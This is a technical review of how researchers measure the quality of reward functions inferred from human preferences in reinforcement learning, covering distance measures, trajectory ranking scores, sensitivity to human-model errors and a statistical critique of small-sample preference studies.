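If an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, it loses at most U × (best return − worst return) × distance in true return. Some such switch loses at least L × (best return − worst return) × distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, whereas EPIC gives only an upper limit. U and L depend on the environment, so a researcher can't work out from a distance of 0.1 alone how much return is at risk. The proofs assume a discount factor below 1 and a finite number of states and actions.

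In 49,152 comparisons between random reward functions in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the return actually lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were much less exact in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but 0.90 alone would suggest that the two equivalent rewards were very different. Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise always increases the estimated distance.

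### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC and STARC need the true reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that can use a person's ranking instead. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC, compares how a person and a reward function rank the same trajectories, which are complete recorded runs such as drives A to D. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

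TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

A person who holds the true reward ranks the four drives A, B, C, D. Under the faulty reward, the order is D, B, A, C. The two rankings agree on two of the six pairs (A over C and B over C) and disagree on four, so TAC is (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33. Without the endless drive D, the score would rise to 0.33, and with only A and C it would be 1. So the result depends heavily on which trajectories a researcher includes. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including qualitatively different behaviours, for instance from agents partly trained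 on different rewards. In the small game they used, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200.

TAC counts every reversed pair equally. In an example from the same paper, a reward function ranks a car with a 10% chance of crashing above one that stays parked, and a person would probably rank them the other way. The other five pairs match the person's ranking, so TAC is 0.67, a fairly high score even though the reward encourages dangerous driving.

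Scaling never changes TAC, and shaping doesn't either if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) met this condition in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, where they used TAC to compare inferred and true rewards for simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving. They ranked 500 trajectories with a shared start, taken from successive stages of training on the true reward, so the set included both poor and good behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) instead used trajectories that came up during training. If each method was scored on its own training run, the methods were tested on different trajectories.

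#### Does the score help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a game in which an agent must find food and water. Participants could see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and each chose both with and without the TAC score. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. Perceived workload on a seven-point scale was 3.19 without the score, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with both the score and the chart.

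The study used the game's own performance measure in place of a human expert, and used the same measure to decide which reward was better. Participants could therefore do well by picking the reward with the higher TAC. The study is good evidence that TAC is useful when the ranking is accurate, but real experts make mistakes, and the study did not count the time it takes to produce a ranking.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task that used human judgements. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips, and participants watched 15 of these pairs. Everyone could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six participants also saw TAC. Agents trained on the final rewards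 landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with TAC and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). Workload was about 30% lower with TAC, but participants still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

The success rates come from very few people. The control group's average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20. With five people, this is possible only if one person's reward almost always worked and the other four people's rewards almost never did. The p-value appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.08.

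#### How many choices it takes

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used TAC to save computing time in a racing game. A language model wrote candidate reward functions, and the system trained agents only on those with the highest TAC. The preferences came from a second AI model, which compared the trained agents. This second model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 79% of the time.

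Ma and colleagues later checked whether TAC could predict which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent. It beat chance comfortably only with about 100 preferences or more. Their main experiments had collected at most 40, so the filter had probably helped little. They also note that nobody has proved that a reward with a higher TAC will train a better agent. The result with 12 trajectories is consistent with this, because it showed only that a small sample gives nearly the same TAC as a large one, and even a precise TAC may poorly predict what an agent will do after training.

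### Held-out choices

A researcher can also set aside some comparisons, infer the reward from the rest, and measure how often it predicts the withheld choices. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses this accuracy as its main measure, on 10,000 pairs whose correct answers are known. It also calculates the loss on those pairs, which shows whether the predicted probabilities are realistic. If there are no ties, TAC on the same pairs is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a TAC of 0.5.

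The main difference is usually in the material, since held-out choices tend to come from the same short clips as the training data. The faulty reward would do extremely well on three-move clips of ordinary steps, goals and crashes, because it ranks every pair as the true reward does unless both clips end in the same way at different moments. But an agent trained on it would drive in circles, which no three-move clip could show. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that training takes an agent away from the behaviour in the test set and into situations where the inferred reward may be wrong.

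It is also unclear how accurately an inferred reward should predict human answers. In the delivery game, the true reward predicted only about 75% of choices, even after the lessons. A wrong reward, such as one with the mistaken penalty for coins, can predict choices better than the true one.

### The return of a trained policy

The most direct test is to train an agent on the inferred reward and see how well it does under the true one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate the best action in every state under the inferred reward and let the vehicle choose at random among equally good ones. They average its true return over the possible starting points and put it on a common scale:

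normalised return = (return of the policy − return of random behaviour) / (best possible return − return of random behaviour)

Random behaviour scores 0, the best possible behaviour scores 1, and anything worse than random scores below 0. The researchers call a score above 0.9 near-optimal. Knox and colleagues introduced this threshold in 2022, but their printed formula divides by only the best possible return. They wrote that optimal policies score 1, which is true of that formula only if random behaviour has a return of zero.

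The return needed to score 0.9 depends on how badly random behaviour performs. Suppose the best possible return is 46. If random driving averages −60, a vehicle needs more than 35.4 points to count as near-optimal. If random driving averages −954, a return of −53 is enough, which is worse than crashing on the first move. Studies should therefore also report the actual returns.

Harmless changes to the reward don't affect this measure, because they don't change what the vehicle does. In a small grid, the researcher can also calculate the best policy almost exactly, but in larger tasks a low score may mean either that the reward was wrong or that training failed. A high score can also be misleading. In the maze experiment, the policy that learned alongside the reward inferred from demonstrations had a true return of about −5.4, close to the best. When Gleave and colleagues trained a new agent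 on the finished reward, its true return was only −27.3.

#### Passing in one environment and failing in another

A trained policy depends only on the parts of a reward function that affect its decisions, so testing the policy can miss errors in the rest. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who likes state A best, then B, then C. If an algorithm infers the order A, C, B, the agent will still go to A, and the test won't expose the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst of the three.

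Changes in how the environment works can have the same effect. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a small grid with a dangerous cliff. Both have the same best route if the agent always moves as intended, but if it sometimes slips, only one makes a longer route worthwhile. A test without slipping would suggest that the rewards are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. STARC compares rewards within one environment, so a researcher who expects slipping has to include it in the calculation.

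### What each measure needs

| Measure | True reward | Environment | Trained policy | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| EPIC | Yes | Only a sample of moves | No | No |
| STARC | Yes | Yes, or samples of what each action leads to | No | No |
| TAC | Only if no person ranks the trajectories | Recorded trajectories | No | Yes, unless the true reward is known |
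| Held-out accuracy | No | Recorded clips | No | Yes |
| Normalised return | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Yu and colleagues warn that one kind of evaluation is often insufficient. A study can use several when the true reward is known and the environment is small, as in the delivery experiments. Normalised return shows whether the inferred reward works on the map, and STARC or EPIC can show whether it might fail on another.

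#### When nobody knows the true reward

Outside such experiments, only TAC and held-out accuracy remain directly usable, so the choice of test material matters a great deal. In a deterministic task, testing on complete runs from the same starting point makes the results depend much less on a preference model, because regret and partial return then agree. It also meets TAC's shared-start condition. But complete runs take longer to watch, and people still have to judge them accurately.

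EPIC can also compare inferred rewards with one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards from different methods or datasets, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share an assumption. For example, ten algorithms that assume partial return could all infer the same mistaken penalty for coins.

Another option is to infer a stand-in for the true reward from a very large set of human data and measure distances from that. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward by EPIC, a reward within 0.10 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward. But the researcher needs some reason to believe that the stand-in is that close. A reward function written by experts can be a poor stand-in even if it trains strong agents. In Gran Turismo, the similarity of an agent's reward to the one used to train a champion-level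 agent had a correlation of only −0.177 with the agent's finishing place (lower is better). Some of the best agents came from rewards that looked quite different from the champion-level agent's.

Researchers can also inspect the reward function itself. Yu and colleagues describe how to use potential shaping to convert a complicated reward into an equivalent one that is easier to display. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, reading the weights may be enough. Anyone who knows that deliveries should be quick would notice that the faulty reward gives a point for every step.

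## Whether better-fitting choices give better rewards

No intervention made people's choices match a preference model perfectly. Even after the lessons, about a quarter of the answers in the delivery game differed from the target model's predictions. How much this matters depends on how errors in the model affect the inferred reward.

### How much a small mismatch can cost

Most theory on this question concerns demonstrations, in which the algorithm is given a record of someone's actions. This theory assumes a *human model*, a formula for the probability of each action under each possible reward function. A preference model plays the same role for comparisons.

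Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For example, suppose a person can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1 and wants either a high setting or a low one. When the person chooses 0.9, the algorithm infers that they want a high setting. But people who want a low setting might have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to choose values very close to 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes the overall probabilities, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. Yet choosing 0.9 is now strong evidence that the person wants a low setting.

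Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide with the very action that the algorithm observed. Under stricter assumptions, they proved a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence is zero if the assumed probabilities of the person's actions are correct, and it grows as they become less accurate. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves as the reward's parameters change. It must be above zero, which roughly means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Because the error is squared, cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the distance between the inferred and true parameters.

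The researchers tested this with simulated biases, such as short-sighted planning, and with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the landing pad's position. They trained a program to imitate the players, treated it as the true human model, and gradually mixed it into the assumed model. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed model approached the imitation. This is encouraging, but in practice the true human model isn't available to mix in, and a revised model may correct one bias while introducing another.

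The guarantee also doesn't cover the partial-return model when both clips in each pair have the same length. Adding a constant to every step's reward then doesn't change the predicted choices, so the curve is flat in that direction, c is zero, and the formula gives no limit. Even a small error in the parameters can be disastrous, as with the faulty reward that made the vehicle drive in circles.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the error with STARC, which reflects how reward functions rank policies. They found that a very small mismatch can produce a very large error under any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. One reason is that people with weak but opposite preferences behave almost alike. Someone who barely prefers the left road and someone who barely prefers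 the right both choose each road about half the time. A tiny error in the model can make the algorithm confuse them, and STARC treats their rewards as opposites because it ignores scale. But this mistake may matter little to the person, who hardly cares which road the agent takes.

Small errors in the discount factor can be more serious. Suppose a person plans with a discount factor of 0.99. Two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping with that factor lead to the same behaviour, so the algorithm can't determine which is correct. But if one state has a potential of 1,000, the two functions differ by 10 points per visit to that state for an agent with a discount factor of 0.98. The error has no upper limit, because the potential can be any size.

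These results describe the worst case across a very wide range of reward functions. An algorithm that considers only a few weights, such as those for coins and brick, rules out many of the troublesome reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidates this way but warn that the true reward must remain among them. They had shown earlier that a wrong temperature does no harm under the standard noisy model of behaviour. Comparisons also avoid errors from wrong assumptions about the options a person had, because the algorithm knows which two clips it showed.

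Later work treats particular kinds of mismatch separately. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies comparisons in tasks where the algorithm has to estimate a partly hidden state. Errors in this estimate add a term to the reward error beyond the usual one for limited data, and more comparisons alone would not remove that term. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. To infer all of this person's preferences, the algorithm needs some evidence of how they rank the worse actions, which they may not provide just by improving over time.

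### When imperfect behaviour reveals more

Even a perfect human model isn't enough to infer the reward if the behaviour it describes reveals little about that reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they valued speed. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, and the others merged.

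| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward (maximum 1.39) | Cosine similarity to the true reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The short-sighted drivers revealed far more about their preferences. A more accurate reward doesn't always lead to better driving. In the table, the return was highest with a planning horizon of five steps, while the similarity was highest with three.

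Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Seven of them could reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality, if the algorithm knew exactly how the person was irrational. When the algorithm wrongly assumed ordinary noisy rationality, the result could be worse than making no inference. In many cases, the algorithm did much better than under that wrong assumption if it knew the kind of irrationality but not its degree.

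All of these people were simulated, but Chan and colleagues suggest training real people to act irrationally, for instance short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task. The lessons in partial return similarly teach people to ignore what happens after a clip. Such training is useful only if the resulting choices distinguish between rewards that call for different behaviour.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

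Algorithms often assume that people choose by partial return, although people's choices tend to follow regret. Knox and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. An algorithm that assumes partial return tries to assign each move a number so that the totals for two clips predict which one people choose. If people compare regret, the numbers that fit are the moves' advantages, because regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. The algorithm then uses these advantages as rewards.

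This is harmless if the advantages are exactly right. On plain road, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. The best move always has an advantage of 0, so the highest return from any cell is also 0, and only the best moves achieve it. Using advantages as rewards is equivalent to potential shaping with each state's true value as its potential. It can also speed up training, because the agent learns immediately whether a move was good. In simulations, agents learned faster from these rewards than from the true ones.

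The trouble comes from errors in the estimate, such as a constant added to every move's value. Suppose the vehicle is five moves from its destination and next to a sheep:

| Constant added | Total for driving to the destination | Total for one move away and back | Total for hitting the sheep | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −96 | Drive to the destination |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 1 | −94.5 | Never finish |
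| −30 | −150 | −62 | −126 | Hit the sheep |

With a constant of 1.5, the vehicle gains a point each time it goes back and forth, so it never finishes. With a constant of −30, every move loses so much reward that crashing immediately is better than making five moves. A vehicle that picks the move with the highest value avoids both problems, because the constant doesn't change which move that is.

Knox and colleagues used loops, routes that start and end in the same state, to predict when using advantages as rewards would change performance. If any loop has a positive total reward, the agent will keep going around it instead of finishing. This is bad for a delivery but helpful in a task that is best continued forever. Using advantages as rewards changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs with simulated choices, and the prediction was right in 73 of those 75.

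Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps, reduces the problem. In the simulations, these clips moved the value of the best action in each state closer to zero but did not remove all of the error. Knox and colleagues think their analysis may explain why partial return works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. They warn against relying on it because the inferred reward may still contain an arbitrary bias towards finishing or never finishing.

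### Rewards inferred in the delivery experiments

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether their interventions improved the inferred rewards as well as the choices. They followed the same procedure in each experiment:

1. They cut every group's data to the size of the smallest group's. This left 1,793 choices per group in the display experiment, 473 in the training experiment and 434 in the question experiment.
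2. They split the choices at random into equal portions. They did this ten times for each portion size.
3. They inferred a reward function from each portion, using the target preference model for both the intervention group and the control group. They entered each pair twice, in both orders, so that the algorithm couldn't learn to favour one side of the screen.
4. They calculated the best driving under each inferred reward and counted the share of portions that led to a normalised return above 0.9.

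In the last step, they used a discount factor of 0.999, because without discounting, a vehicle that never finished would have an infinitely negative return. When fitting the regret model, they kept the reward with the lowest loss instead of the final one, because Knox and colleagues had found in 2022 that the loss tended to rise and fall in cycles.

The researchers plotted the shares as curves without printing the percentages, and they compared the curves by eye instead of with a significance test.

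| Intervention | Target model | Did choices move significantly toward it? | Did more portions lead to near-optimal driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | Yes | Yes, except for a tie at the largest portion size |
| Display | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons | Partial return | Yes | No, fewer did |
| Lessons | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
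| Question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Regret | No | Yes |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | No | Yes |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | No | Only with larger portions |

Eight of the ten interventions improved the inferred rewards, but these improvements did not closely follow the changes in people's choices. Rewards improved in five of the six cases where choices moved significantly toward the target model, and in three of the four where they did not. Ten comparisons are too few to show that a closer fit to the model makes no difference, but they are only weak evidence that it caused the improvements.

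In the delivery game, the lessons in partial return did worse than the control, according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' summary table. The claim in their conclusion that all the training interventions led to better rewards is therefore wrong for these lessons.

### Why better partial-return choices gave worse rewards

Teaching people about partial return made their choices fit that model much better, but the rewards inferred from those choices often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable pairs in which one drive ends early, the same gap in the data that had made partial return fail in the 2022 study.

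In 72 of the 500 pairs, one drive ended early, but the algorithm needs early arrivals as well as early crashes. Suppose one vehicle hits a sheep on its first move and another makes three plain moves. Attentive participants will choose the plain moves. The algorithm can account for this by lowering the reward for hitting a sheep or by raising the reward for a plain move. If it raises the reward for a plain move above zero, the vehicle may earn more by never finishing. Early arrivals have the opposite effect, because when people prefer a vehicle that arrives on its first move to one that makes three plain moves, the algorithm can account for their choice by lowering the reward for plain moves.

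To test their explanation, the researchers added 50 artificial pairs to each group's data. In each pair, one vehicle reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. The researchers generated the answers using the partial-return model with the true reward. Partial return then led to near-optimal driving more often for all three groups and at every portion size. The regret model's results stayed about the same, as the researchers expected, because it doesn't have this problem.

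This is good evidence that missing pairs contributed to the failure, but it doesn't show that the lessons can produce good rewards without help, because the added answers came from the reward function that the algorithm was supposed to infer. The answers are probably realistic, since few people would prefer the vehicle that hadn't arrived. But the researchers could easily have collected real ones, as 50 pairs is only one participant's share. They could also have added 50 ordinary pairs with equally accurate answers, to check that the early arrivals, and not just the cleaner data, caused the improvement.

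The missing pairs also don't explain why the trained group did worse than the control group, which judged the same pairs. The trained group may have followed partial return too closely. If people follow it exactly, their choices between clips of equal length can't show whether a constant was added to the reward for every move. Untrained people look ahead, so their choices contain some evidence that reaching the destination is good.

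The results for the regret group seem to support this idea. When the researchers fitted that group's choices with the partial-return model, the rewards often led to good driving even though the model was wrong for those choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had learned something like the advantage function. This can't be the whole explanation because a move's advantage depends on where the destination is, and the algorithm could assign values only to fixed features such as coins and brick.

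Other results do not fit the idea that the lessons worked too well. The question about "immediate outcomes" also moved choices toward partial return on the same set of pairs, but it improved the rewards. The lessons in partial return also improved rewards in the space game. With such small groups, chance could explain some of these differences.

### Better rewards without a measurable change in choices

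Some people learned to compare regret in the delivery game and then judged clips from the space game. The regret model predicted their choices no more accurately than the control group's, but the rewards inferred from their choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

A model can predict two groups' answers equally accurately and the inferred rewards can still differ, because they depend on which predictions are wrong as well as how many. Suppose the regret model predicts 75 of 100 answers correctly in each group, and 25 of the pairs test whether people value a gold nugget. If the wrong predictions for one group are spread evenly across all the pairs, its members still choose the nugget in about 19 of the 25. If the wrong predictions for the other group are all on the nugget pairs, its members never choose the nugget, and the algorithm will infer that nuggets are bad.

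The lessons may therefore have made people's errors less systematic without making them less common. Researchers could check this by grouping the errors by what differs between the two clips, such as a nugget or an asteroid field. The improvement may also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people.

Researchers can find out whether their clips contain enough information before they recruit anyone. They can simulate people who follow the target model exactly, using several plausible reward functions, and check whether the algorithm can infer each function from the planned pairs. If it can't, teaching real people to follow the model more closely won't solve the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares complete trajectories instead of short clips, so that a wrong preference model doesn't distort its test of whether a method can correct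 a faulty reward.

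## Statistical analysis: what it takes to show that rewards improved

In the delivery game's training experiment, each group gave almost 500 usable answers, but these came from only ten people. Someone who misunderstands roadblocks will misjudge one roadblock pair after another, and a careful person will do well on nearly everything. A group's results therefore depend heavily on which ten people were in it, and asking them more questions does little to change that.

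*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) warns against treating repeated measurements of one subject as if each came from a new subject. Researchers should instead count *experimental units*, the smallest things they can randomly assign to a condition. A person assigned to a lesson is one unit, even if that person answers 50 questions. In Lazic's example, researchers split ten rats into two groups and test each rat on three days. If they treat the 30 scores as independent, p = 0.045. If they count each rat as one unit, the same test statistic gives p = 0.069.

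Pseudoreplication is common. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Lazic found it in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little information to check. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) reports that it affects more than half of published experiments in some fields.

### What 500 answers are worth

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for studies that assign whole classes of students to a teaching method. It works equally well for people who each give many answers:

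design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the *within-person correlation*. ρ is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person is always right or always wrong. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

The table applies this to a group of ten people with 50 answers each. The second column shows the standard deviation of people's underlying accuracy, assuming an average of 75%. The last column shows how often comparing two such groups would give p < 0.05 if the intervention did nothing and the test treated all answers as independent.

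| Within-person correlation | Variation in accuracy between people | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 10 points | 3.45 | 145 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 19 points | 10.8 | 46 | 55% |

According to the same source, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, though the range is very wide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not report theirs, but they released their data, so anyone can estimate it. When the correlation can't be estimated, researchers can report the effective sample size for a range of possible values. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* (2026) did this for a survey of 536 participants from 12 class sections, which did not record the section each participant belonged to. It reported that correlations from 0.01 to 0.10 would reduce the sample to the equivalent of 373 to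 100 independent people.

Recruiting more people helps much more than asking each person more questions. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, doubling the number of answers from each of ten people raises the equivalent number of independent answers only from 46 to 48, and more questions can never raise it above 50. Doubling the number of people instead raises it to 93.

### The tests in the delivery experiments

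Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three standard tests, and all of them treated the answer as the unit.

In the display experiment, the groups judged different clip pairs, so the researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test. It ranks the cross-entropy losses of all the answers from two groups and checks whether one group's losses tend to be lower. The test assumes that the answers are independent.

In the later experiments, the groups judged the same clip pairs, so the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test subtracts one group's loss from the other's for each clip pair, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. If the intervention has no effect, the differences should be symmetric around zero. The test also assumes that the differences are independent of one another.

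Matching prevents one group from getting easier comparisons, but the two answers to a matched pair still come from different people. Suppose Ana, who had the lesson, and Ben, who did not, judge the same 50 pairs. If Ana was already more careful than Ben before the lesson, most of the 50 differences will favour the lesson, and the test will treat them as 50 independent pieces of evidence even though they all come from comparing the same two people.

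The researchers compared accuracy using Fisher's exact test on a table of correct and incorrect predictions in the two groups. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least as uneven with the same row and column totals. It also assumes independent answers and doesn't account for the matching of clip pairs.

### Checking the printed results

The paper reports some of these tests inconsistently. For the accuracy of people who learned partial return and then judged clips from the space game, its summary table gives p < 0.01, while the appendix gives p = 0.049. The table's caption lists the Wilcoxon test for accuracy in the experiments with matched pairs, but the appendix lists Fisher's test for all of them. Using different tests could explain the different p-values, but several p-values in the appendix also can't be derived from the accuracies reported there.

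In the delivery game's regret lessons, for example, accuracy was 68.8% for the control group and 75.4% for the trained group, from datasets of 473 and 491 answers. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but the appendix reports 0.0025. The exact denominators are uncertain, because no whole number of correct answers out of 473 comes to 68.8%. The researchers may have counted ties as half correct or dropped some pairs. Even if all 500 answers in each group counted, the p-value would be about 0.02. A misplaced decimal point could explain the appendix's figure.

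The appendix does not give the size of the space game datasets, but an accuracy of 86.29% requires at least 124 answers (107 correct), unless ties count as half. Even with about 124 answers in each group, a gap between 60.0% and 86.29% would give p < 0.00001, not 0.049.

The next table shows recalculations of all four accuracy results that the paper reports as significant in the experiments with matched pairs, assuming about 480 answers per group in the space game. The last two columns allow for the design effect and for having only nine or ten people per group.

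| Result | Accuracy (control, intervention) | Printed p | Recalculated, answers independent | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons, partial return | 53.7%, 75.5% | 0.0012 | < 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Lessons, regret | 68.8%, 75.4% | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Lessons, new game, partial return | 60.0%, 86.3% | 0.049 | < 0.000001 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Question, partial return | 54.8%, 65.2% | 0.0157 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

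Three of the four printed values are too large, so the errors do not consistently favour the interventions. Clustering matters more than these errors. The results for the partial return lessons remain statistically significant across this range of correlations in both games, but a correlation of just 0.01 would raise the p-value for the regret lessons above 0.05. These estimates ignore the matching of clip pairs, and accounting for it could make the evidence somewhat stronger.

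The fitted scale in the preference model causes another problem. The signed-rank test normally ignores clip pairs on which both groups have the same loss. In the experiment with random tunnels, one group chose the path it would prefer "to start with". When the researchers scored this group and the control group by change in expected return, the reported statistic (W = 3,452.5, p = 0.876) implies that the losses differed on about 118 clip pairs. When they scored the same answers by regret, W was 26,671, which requires at least 231 differing pairs.

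The likely reason is that each group had its own best-fitting scale. If two clips differ by 6 points, choosing the better one has a loss of 0.44 at a scale of 0.10 and 0.48 at a scale of 0.08, so people in different groups can give the same answer and have different losses. A small difference in scale can therefore create hundreds of small differences in loss, mostly in the same direction, and the test counts each as separate evidence. This comparison produced the only significant result of the tunnel experiment, so somebody should repeat it with one scale for both groups.

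Even the number of people in the display experiment is unclear. The paper says 39 people in the partial-return group judged up to 50 pairs each, which is at most 1,950 answers. But the appendix lists 2,532, from 39 people in a first round and 25 in a second. Unless some people took part twice, the group had 64 members. Lazic recommends that papers always report the sample size, the test statistic, its degrees of freedom and the exact p-value, so that readers can find such problems.

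### Analyses that count people

#### One number per person

The simplest remedy is to calculate each person's accuracy or average loss and compare those numbers. If each set of 50 clip pairs goes to one person in each group, ten sets give ten differences. The signed-rank test then measures how surprising these differences would be if the lesson did nothing. In that case, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations of signs. *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2017) describes how to get an exact p-value by going through all of them.

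If the trained person does better in all ten sets, the two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, the lowest possible with ten sets. If they do worse in one set, the p-value is between 0.004 and 0.084, depending on how large that difference is. With five sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.06.

For groups that judged different clips, Jiang and colleagues describe clustered versions of the Mann-Whitney test. One sums the ranks of each person's answers and calculates how the result would vary if the group labels were shuffled between people. Another applies the usual test to one randomly picked answer per person and averages the statistic over all possible picks. The second remains valid when the number of answers per person is related to how people choose, for instance because uncertain people often answer "can't tell".

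When every person works under every condition, the sample size is still the number of people. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot study that combined a repaired starting distribution with a message, 12 people gave 960 answers. The researchers inferred a separate reward for each person, condition and task, and their tests had 11 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people. In their Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues tested each participant's reward function on 125 landings and correctly averaged the results into one success rate per person, so the comparison used 11 numbers instead of 1,375.

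#### Mixed models

Averaging each person's answers discards information about which clip pairs were difficult. A *mixed model* keeps every answer and allows for differences between people and between clip pairs. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, explains that both matter because researchers usually want to generalize beyond the people and problems in their sample.

For clip comparisons, a useful model is

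log-odds of choosing clip A = (a + b × lesson + person) × P + (c + d × lesson + person) × V + clip pair

P is the difference in partial return between the two clips, and V is the difference in how much the state value changes over each clip. "Lesson" is 1 for trained people and 0 for the others. The two "person" terms let the weights on P and V vary from person to person, and "clip pair" accounts for anything else that makes one clip more attractive. Someone who follows partial return gives V no weight, while someone who follows regret weighs P and V equally.

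This makes the result easier to interpret than an accuracy score. If the lesson in partial return changes the rule people use, b should be positive and d negative. If it only makes people more careful or more familiar with the rewards, both weights should rise.

The researcher must decide how many such individual differences to include. As *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* (2025) explains for experiments on speech, a model that allows people to respond differently to a condition tends to produce fewer false positives but can also hide real effects. A complicated model may also fail to fit. In *ManyBabies 3* (2026), a study of infants across many laboratories, the researchers planned in advance the order in which to remove terms if this happened, so they couldn't choose a simpler model after seeing which one gave the better result.

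A mixed model would be hard to fit to the training experiment. Each clip pair has only one answer per group, so the model can hardly separate how confusing the pair is from how confused the person judging it was. Having several people in each group judge the same pairs would help. Ten people are also too few to estimate reliably how much people differ.

#### Ratings

When people rate how strongly they prefer a clip, the gap between "slightly" and "moderately" may not equal the gap between "moderately" and "strongly". Dandekar and colleagues faced this problem in their driving study and found no standard non-parametric test for repeated ratings from more than two groups. They compared each person's average rating, which correctly treats each person as one observation but assumes the ratings are evenly spaced. It also gives someone who was extremely confident about two answers the same weight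 as someone who was extremely confident about all fifteen.

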